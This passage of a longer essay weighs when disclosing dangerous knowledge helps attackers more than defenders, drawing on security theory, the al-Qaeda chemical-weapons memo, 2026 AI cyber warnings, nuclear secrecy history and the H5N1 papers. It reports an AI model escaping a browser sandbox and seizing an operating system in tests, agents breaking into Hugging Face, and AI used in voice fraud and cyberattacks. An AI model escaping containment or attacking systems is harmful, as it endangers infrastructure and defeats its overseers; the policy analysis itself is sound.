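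## When does a disclosure help attackers more than defenders?

Pell's public warning would reach people who want to attack power stations as well as the engineers who maintain the equipment. Which group it would help more depends on what each could do with the news and how much of it they already knew.

### What each side already knows

Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system isn't safe if it depends on keeping its design secret. The military tradition holds the opposite, that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain how both could be right.

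*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises an argument by Swire, a legal scholar, that contrasts open-source software, whose code anyone can read, with military defences. Swire argued that flaws in software are hard to keep secret, so publishing the code gives hackers little information they couldn't find themselves, and programmers who hear of a flaw can fix it. An army that published a map of its land mines, however, would tell the enemy something new and learn little from outsiders.

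*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explained that Swire's model rates each factor as high or low rather than assigning numbers. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. A suspect who makes another call on a tapped phone learns nothing about the tap, so keeping it secret works well, whereas a hacker who attacks a program learns something from every failure. In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) argued against Swire that an attacker can run a program as many times as it takes. Swire answered that this isn't always possible, for instance when the program runs on someone else's computer.

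Attackers who buy a second-hand power station controller can experiment on it in private for months, but their first attempt on a working station may set off an alarm. AI agents make repeated attempts easier, so secrecy probably doesn't protect publicly available equipment for as long as it used to.

A 2010 study by Shapiro and Siegel, which Shevlane and Dafoe cite, examined when a government should publish facts that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. The decision depended on how likely terrorists were to know the facts already and how well the government could use openness to get the weaknesses fixed.

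Expected damage is roughly the chance that attackers have the knowledge, times the share of targets still unprotected, times the damage if every target were unprotected (the worst case). Suppose attackers have an 80 per cent chance of finding a software flaw by themselves, and 90 per cent of users would be unprotected when they did. Expected damage is then 72 per cent of the worst case. If publication ensures that attackers know about the flaw, but also prompts enough users to update that only 40 per cent remain unprotected, expected damage falls to 40 per cent of the worst case.

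Now suppose attackers have a 2 per cent chance of working out how to make a dangerous virus. Publication raises that to 6 per cent and cuts the unprotected share of the population from 95 to 90 per cent, so expected damage nearly triples. Publication reduces expected damage only if it shrinks the unprotected share by a larger factor than it raises the attackers' chances.

### Why some dangers have no patch

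Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over the language model GPT-2. OpenAI had withheld the model's full weights in February 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could build such a model anyway and that studying an attack helps people defend against it. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile.

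Those arguments often hold for software. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

Other dangers lack some or all of these features. There is still no vaccine for HIV, so a paper that helped someone make a virus as hard to vaccinate against would do little to help doctors stop it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was for each building to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Disclosures in nuclear engineering favor attackers even more, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone improve a bomb shelter.

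Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble flaws in locks more than flaws in software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People routinely recognise each other by voice, and they can't quickly change that habit. Detectors are of limited help, because attackers can train their systems to evade a detector they can obtain. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

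The table applies the main factors to three kinds of capability. The entries are rough judgements.

| Factor | Cyber: finding flaws in power-station equipment | Biological: helping to make a pathogen | Persuasion: imitating a trusted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Probably | States might, most groups would not | Almost certainly |
| Can they use what they learn? | Yes, if they have a capable model | Only with laboratory skill | Yes, with little skill |
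| Can defenders remove the weakness? | Usually, one flaw at a time | Sometimes, with a vaccine or drug | Rarely |
| How fast does a fix spread? | Days for a website, years for old equipment | Months or years | Slowly, as habits change |
| Who gains more from existence disclosure? | Defenders, if repairs follow | Often attackers | Defenders, slightly |
| Who gains more from method disclosure? | Attackers until the repairs are done | Attackers | Attackers |

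The persuasion column is the most debatable. METR's example of image generators suggested that a warned public is harder to fool. Shevlane and Dafoe were less hopeful about warning society, because constant suspicion is a burden and people may stop believing true information too. A narrower warning can avoid some of these problems. For example, a firm that hears about cloned voices can require staff to call back on a known number before they send money.

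A cyber capability differs from a single flaw because a model that can find flaws in many products leaves defenders with a long list of repairs, most of them unknown until someone runs the model. But defenders can run such models too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Few owners of power-station equipment could install repairs at that rate.

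Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that a publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range they called the Goldilocks zone. Publishing an insight helps strong research groups that had just missed it. Publishing code helps weaker groups, and publishing weights helps anyone who couldn't afford to train the model. If Pell only names the capability, he most helps attackers who already have a capable model but hadn't thought of using it against power stations.

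An insider might argue that a colleague will disclose the information anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept that excuse, at least when the colleague is another researcher. They thought researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise each could justify publishing by saying that others would. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of one warning, because disclosing a fact helps attackers less if it is about to come out anyway.

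### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known example of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief, Mohammed Atef, on 15 April 1999. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that the West had worked on them since before the First World War, but "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

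A passage from Peter Bergen's *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, reposted on 911plus, traces the letter to a computer that the *Wall Street Journal* recovered after the fall of the Taliban. The newspaper reported on the computer's contents on 31 December 2001, and Alan Cullison wrote about them again in *The Atlantic* in September 2004. The many later quotations come from those reports, so they aren't independent evidence.

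The memo deserves some weight because it was private, so Zawahiri wasn't trying to frighten the public, and because the work soon followed. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2010), Zawahiri and Atef started a chemical and biological programme in May 1999, after studying Western books and publications. Its budget was only $2,000 to $4,000.

But Zawahiri was also recommending the idea to a colleague, and may have simplified how the group came to it. A few months earlier, when an interviewer asked about nuclear and chemical weapons, Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons to defend Muslims a religious duty. Al-Qaeda's leaders were therefore already thinking about such weapons, and the public worry may only have made biological weapons a higher priority. The memo doesn't show which warnings Zawahiri had noticed, how many other groups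 heard the same warnings and did nothing, or how many hospitals and governments prepared because of them.

So the memo is good evidence that attention hazards happen, but poor evidence of how often. Its most useful detail is that Zawahiri was impressed by the claim that biological weapons were easy to make. Their existence was no secret. Similarly, it would be riskier for Pell to write "an amateur could now black out a city" than "owners of this equipment should inspect it".

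### How much help attackers actually get

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few direct measurements of how much AI helps beginners. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on tasks that modelled the laboratory work of building a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models with safety filters switched off.

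Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. People with AI got further through most of the steps, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

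So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The models tested are also more than a year old, and today's are far more capable. Hong and colleagues suggested that the result might be explained by beginners not knowing enough to spot a wrong answer or work out what to ask next. If so, most of the participants knew too little to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

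The trial didn't test the effect of disclosure, because both groups could read the same public warnings and differed only in their access to the models. The organisers also gave everyone a goal, so the trial couldn't show whether a disclosure would give people a goal they didn't have before, which is how an attention hazard works.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the centre attributed the rise to attackers combining software built for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It stressed that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster, at lower cost and more persistently.

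That rise began soon after the public warnings of August and September, but the timing proves little because open models were also improving and attack software was spreading. Attackers could have learned what AI could do by trying it. Nobody can separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the tools without a comparison group that had the same tools but never heard the warnings.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* comes closer to measuring the effect of disclosure itself. It compares software flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population. This is fairly strong evidence that the manner of disclosure matters, but details of a specific flaw give an attacker much more to work with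 than news that an AI model can find flaws.

### The labs' own warnings in 2026

OpenAI warned the public twice about Astra before releasing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in its safety rules. OpenAI had come to that view only the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level.

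A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of a well-protected operating system. In another test, it found and exploited two unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

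Attackers learned from the public statement that AI could break into browsers and operating systems, but they had been attacking both for decades. They also already knew AI could do such work, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Defenders learned how serious OpenAI thought the danger was. The statement was mostly existence disclosure, so a hospital couldn't tell from it which program to repair. The useful method disclosure was going privately to the maintainers, who could make the repairs.

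The timing limited its value. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the second. OpenAI at first restricted the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

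OpenAI also had a commercial reason to describe its next product as exceptionally powerful. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up to his 2004 model, treats security and competitive motives separately, because a disclosure may benefit a firm even if it makes no one safer.

On 27 August, between the two statements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims. They listed old software, missing updates, weak passwords and other weak login checks, and staff accounts with too many permissions as weaknesses.

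Attackers already knew all of that. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) noted that hackers were already targeting American water systems with what appeared to be AI-written code. SpecterOps, one of the signatories, gave the existing weaknesses as a reason for signing in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (Frank, 2026). The deadline was not new either, since the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had said in June that the timeline was months rather than years.

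The letter therefore carried little attention hazard, but it also told defenders almost nothing new. Its most likely benefit was to give overworked security teams a document, signed by the companies that make the models, to show a finance director. Poorly funded defenders need money and staff more than information, and Sabin pointed out that the signatories did not commit to any spending or deadlines. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told CPO Magazine that the only substantive recommendation was to share more of the technical signs of an attack.

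The letter did include advice that would suit a power station. It said that engineers who can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service should protect it in other ways, which might mean disconnecting it from the internet. Pell could tell them which equipment to disconnect first, but that information would be new to some attackers as well as to the engineers.

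## What did nuclear secrecy achieve, and what did its insiders give away?

In 1939, physicists faced a choice like Pell's. Chemists in Germany had just discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by particles called neutrons, and had published the finding almost at once. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it would set off a chain reaction, which could be used in a power station or a bomb.

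### Szilard's request

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. On 2 February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on fission, and suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on a plan. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the proposal, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

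Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately.

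The plan came close to working, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on letters and interviews. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Even Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, whose first response to Szilard had been "Nuts!", reluctantly let a senior colleague decide. But Joliot-Curie then replied that he would publish.

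Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed to be first to win funding for nuclear power. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. A mistaken news report had convinced his team that Americans had already published the main result. The French believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. They also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Their refusal to join the pact is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

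The French paper appeared on 22 April. It put the number of neutrons released per fission at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Even if the pact had succeeded, it might not have gained much time. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Because several physicists already had the idea, the pact could have hidden only a measurement, which German physicists could have made themselves.

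### The graphite measurement

Szilard had more success in 1940, after the war had begun. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring, Fermi and a student found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side.

In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without noticing its relevance to bombs. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a voluntary scheme to journal editors. Editors would send papers on fission to his committee, which would share sensitive ones with a limited group of researchers and have them published later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission,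 with no help from the government. Unlike the 1939 plan, the scheme needed the agreement of only one country's editors.

Weart thought that publishing the graphite figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and never built a working reactor.

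On this account, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's figure would have corrected. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime results with modern data in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and rejected that account. Bothe's graphite was the purest that Germany produced in quantity, but it contained about twice as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the worst graphite Fermi considered, so Bothe was right that it was unsuitable. Fermi's 1940 figure was too low, almost certainly because of flaws in his experiment. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and the government gave them the highest priority for turning it into graphite. Germany was short of such material even for making steel.

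The German army also learned about the impurities without Fermi's help. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported them in April 1941, and the army concluded in a review the following February that purer graphite was practically impossible to make. Knowing Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to look harder for a purer source, but it couldn't have given them one. Keeping the figure secret was an easy precaution that probably made less difference than Weart believed.

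Some published results did little to help rivals, who overlooked them. Ord noted that Soviet physicists published their own favourable findings on graphite in an American journal in 1940, apparently without the Germans noticing. The Berkeley paper on the first step to plutonium did not help the Soviet programme until 1943, when spies' reports made its importance clear.

A harmless-looking paper could also help a rival. Historian of the Soviet bomb David Holloway gave an example in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Rudolf Peierls wondered whether he should publish a mathematical paper in Britain, but did so, and two Soviet physicists used its method to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need.

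### Flerov and the missing papers

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make. He found no response and no new American papers on fission. The best-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

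Ord dates the Soviet realisation to 1940 and doubts that the United States could have avoided giving this clue. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but it is hard to hide that a whole field has stopped publishing. A lab like Wexcombe could give a similar hint if its researchers published on everything except attacks on industrial equipment.

Flerov interpreted the silence correctly, but he may have had little effect. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, and Holloway traced that order to intelligence about German work. Soviet spies had already sent Moscow a far better clue in autumn 1941, the British government's MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it at the time, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow.

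### Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the spies

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Its programme had learned from the bombing, from an official American report and from spies inside the American project.

| Source | What the Soviet programme learned | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | A bomb works, and the United States has it | A small project became a crash programme |
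| Smyth Report, August 1945 | The outline of how the Americans did it | Confirmation of what spies had reported |
| Spies, 1941–45 | The plutonium route and a detailed bomb design | A saving of perhaps six months to two years |

In early 1945 at most about 1,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project. In May its leaders asked for 400 more. After Hiroshima, Stalin told the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense, although the war had ruined the country. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

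Stalin's government had known about the American project for years, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that some of the spies' reports were a trap. Soviet leaders felt no urgency even just before the first American test, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Ord considered the fact that a bomb was feasible one of the most important secrets. A government that can't tell whether a weapon will take years or decades is in the same position as Tarn before Pell's warning.

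Hiroshima removed that doubt, but it also gave Stalin a much stronger reason to want a bomb, because a rival now had one and had used it. No one can say how much of the expansion each one caused. The bombing also made the stolen methods more useful, because the men in charge had distrusted them until then.

The US government released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, expected his scientists to talk once they went home, so he wanted a public line between what they could discuss and what could send them to prison. The report covered the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs but left out the design of the plutonium bomb.

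The Soviets already knew most of it, but they did learn something from a correction. The first edition mentioned a problem that can shut down a reactor. Groves had meant to keep that problem secret, and the second edition left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the editions line by line and realised that the missing sentence mattered.

The report was rather more helpful to people who had no spies. In autumn 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars in which they started from the report and worked out what they could of the rest. By early 1946 they had compiled a technical book, as Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012) recounts.

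The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British bomb project in 1941 and moved to the American laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. He gave the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. His colleagues suspected nothing, according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to help the Soviets, and he passed on information about the same bomb.

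In a 1997 statement, Hall said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, particularly if an economic depression followed the war. He said he had at first meant only to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed. That would have been an existence disclosure to a single government, but he ended up giving away part of the method. He gave this account more than fifty years later and it may flatter him, but it resembles what happened in Pell's newspaper interview.

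Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviets. Ord wrote that the usual estimate is one to two years, and cited Richard Rhodes for the two-year figure. Rhodes's main reason was that the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* puts Fuchs's contribution at six months to two years. A reviewer for the CIA went further and called the 1949 Soviet test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration.

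Soviet scientists rejected that view in the 1990s, after former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb. They agreed that the spies had helped them avoid approaches that wouldn't work, but said they had solved many remaining problems themselves. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and his colleagues repeated the work. This made the information more reliable but reduced the time it saved.

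A shortage of uranium also limited the gain, because a better bomb design can't save time while a country is still waiting for the material to put in it. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would find enough uranium. According to Kurchatov, 100 tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

In 1946, before anyone in the West knew about Fuchs, the CIA thought the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. It had one in 1949, one to four years earlier, which offers a rough check on the estimate that spying saved one or two years. If that estimate is right, the Soviet Union would otherwise have taken five or six years after Hiroshima to get the bomb, so the spies shortened the wait by a fifth to a third. That is a large effect for a few people, but an estimate of what would have happened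 without them can't be very precise.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, started an experiment to test whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear bomb. It hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. Three took part, and one left early. They could use only unclassified books and papers, and they received basic help with computing. When they needed to test an explosive component, they described the test and the laboratory's experts gave them the likely result.

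The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work. The laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible. By then twenty years of open publications had made the physics much easier to learn. Unlike governments in 1940, the participants also knew from the start that bombs worked.

The physicists didn't build anything, so they didn't have to produce plutonium or machine parts. Experts also supplied them with test results that would otherwise have required a long programme of real explosions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that secrecy about design had become a weak barrier to a competent country, but it provides little evidence about how soon such a country could have a weapon.

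### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, prepared to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer, Howard Morland, was a journalist with little training in physics. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, one of them by a co-inventor of the bomb. The Department of Energy sued to stop publication, and in March a federal judge temporarily banned it.

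The government relied on a rule known as "born secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons counts as "Restricted Data" from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless the government decides otherwise. The rule applies to anyone, including people who have never seen a secret document. D'Agostino (2021) explained that the bomb seemed so singular a threat that ordinary secrecy law wasn't enough. The government used this power over privately produced work as recently as 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021).

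In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional.

By suing, the government made the article famous and told readers that Morland's guesses were worth taking seriously. The harm may have been limited, because five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs and any other country would have had to build an ordinary atomic bomb first. A lab that tries to suppress a former employee's article could likewise reveal more than the article would have alone.

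### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. Israel neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, though foreign governments had long suspected that it did. Vanunu secretly took about 60 photographs inside the centre, including in the underground plant that produced plutonium. In 1986 he brought them to *The Sunday Times* in London.

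The newspaper asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, to question him in detail. It also put the story to the Israeli embassy. On 5 October it reported that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. The paper printed only some of the photographs and described the plant and the arsenal without explaining how to build a bomb.

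Before the newspaper published Vanunu's story, an Israeli agent persuaded him to travel with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel. The newspaper's weeks of checking had made the story believable but had also given the agents time to find him. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, of which he spent nearly 12 in solitary confinement. Israel has restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners since his release in 2004. Bostrom calls the risk of becoming a target because of what one knows a knowing-too-much hazard.

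Israeli policy hardly changed after Vanunu's disclosure. The government still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and still doesn't allow international inspectors into Dimona. There is also no public evidence that his information helped another country build a bomb. The disclosure was mainly about the existence and size of an arsenal, and it gave the public a far better estimate with little apparent risk of proliferation. It didn't produce the debate or the controls he had hoped for, because no one with power over the programme had to respond.

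### What secrecy cost

Secrecy also slowed the people it was meant to protect. The German army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never saw Hanle's results on the impurities in his graphite. In the United States, the head of the government's uranium committee filed away the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists, and a physicist from the British project had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied.

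Later in 1941 President Roosevelt gave control of nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Manhattan Project scientists were told to leave the subject alone. Ord thought this was a large mistake, because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking about what the bomb would mean.

*Restricted Data*, historian Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how many politicians after 1945 spoke of "the secret" of the bomb as if it were one fact that the country could lock away. That belief encouraged hopes of a long monopoly and suspicion of the scientists who knew better. A review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books puts the current cost of classification at roughly $20 billion a year. That figure covers all government secrets, so the nuclear share is smaller. It also leaves out the research that never happened because people couldn't share their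 work.

### The second barrier

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although the basic ideas have been public for decades. This is partly because of treaties and alliances, and partly because the material is hard to get. The Manhattan Project employed 125,000 people at its peak and spent about 80 per cent of its budget on plants for producing enriched uranium and plutonium, compared with 8 per cent on Los Alamos and other research. According to the CERN Courier, Szilard and other scientists told politicians that the ideas would get out and that fissionable material was the real obstacle.

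That obstacle could delay a determined country but not stop it. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviets found large deposits in East Germany the following year.

Computing power is AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material. Advanced chips are hard to make, and governments can restrict their sale. But a training run of 10^26 operations might cost $140 million, around 1/200 of the Manhattan Project's roughly $30 billion in 2016 money. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed, whereas no discovery since 1945 has let anyone make a bomb without fissile material.

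The weights of a trained model are an even weaker barrier. Like plutonium, they take a large, expensive plant to produce, but a thief can copy them in hours and leave the originals in place. Making a pathogen would still take laboratory skill, but attacking a power station may need little more than a network connection, and using a new way to break a cipher may need only a computer.

Ord guessed that even a group with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. He concluded that AI developers can't leave safety research until just before they build the most powerful systems. His estimate rests mostly on one unusually successful spying effort, which had many ideological sympathisers to recruit from. But even after Fuchs described the bomb in 1945, Stalin still had to find uranium, whereas Tarn might already own all the chips it needed to use Wexcombe's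 full method if Pell revealed it.

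## What do cases from biology and chemical weapons show?

Using a dangerous biological finding takes far less equipment than making plutonium, so biologists can't rely on the scarcity of materials to contain a leak. Since 2001 they have tried publishing everything, withholding the key data, warning the world years in advance, and repairing a weakness privately before announcing it. Insiders in the Soviet weapons programmes had a harder choice, because their superiors ran the programmes.

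### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid" and the result "very bad news". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

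The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over them. In December it voted unanimously against publishing either in full. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits to medicine and to the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk that someone would use the work as a weapon. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the board wanted the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments, and wanted authorised researchers to receive those details privately.

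Nobody had a way to share the withheld details with only the flu laboratories and health ministries that qualified. Someone would have had to choose the recipients, send them the details, and make sure they kept them secret. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency would take it on. American export rules were another obstacle. They exempt research that scientists publish openly, so the withheld details might have needed licences to go abroad.

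In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva called for full publication. The US government then asked its board to review revised papers, which made the viruses seem less dangerous. None of Fouchier's ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died. On 30 March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the board's meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

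Meanwhile the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to an American journal, because European rules control knowledge with possible military uses. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. The medical centre challenged the requirement, and a Dutch court upheld it in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, since Fouchier already had his licence, so the courts never settled whether a government may require one for a biology paper.

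No known attack or outbreak has come from the two papers in more than fourteen years. Their value is hard to measure. Supporters said health officials could use them to check wild viruses for the same changes. Lewis and colleagues described a dilemma in which publishing helps a person who wants to make a pandemic virus, but secrecy makes it harder to notice one evolving in birds.

The attempt at secrecy came too late to hide much. Fouchier had already announced that such a virus was possible, and the public quarrel showed that experts found his approach especially frightening. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after scientists had submitted them to a journal. Lewis and colleagues recommended making such decisions before the research starts.

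American rules have since moved in that direction. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists who want federal money for work that could make a pathogen more dangerous to first write a plan for limiting the risks. The plan can include alerting a journal before they submit a paper. The policy also bars federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of making a pathogen spread more easily, if serious harm could result, so Fouchier's experiment would probably not qualify today.

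### Mousepox and botulinum toxin

Lewis and colleagues describe two other cases, in which scientists made opposite choices. In 2001 an Australian team looking for a way to control mice reported creating a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30 per cent of the people it infected, so readers worried that someone could make a smallpox virus that defeated the vaccine.

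The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another group might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics answered that the paper could only help someone trying to improve smallpox. Other scientists at the same institution thought that experts could have predicted the result. If they were right, specialists learned little from the paper, but less skilled readers may have learned something they would never have worked out. The paper also helped defenders, because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

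In 2013 a different team announced a new type of botulinum toxin, a deadly poison made by bacteria, and reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it. The team withheld the genetic sequence until someone could develop an antidote. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that few other laboratories could work on an antidote or check the claim. When other laboratories received the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin did work, and they reported this in 2016.

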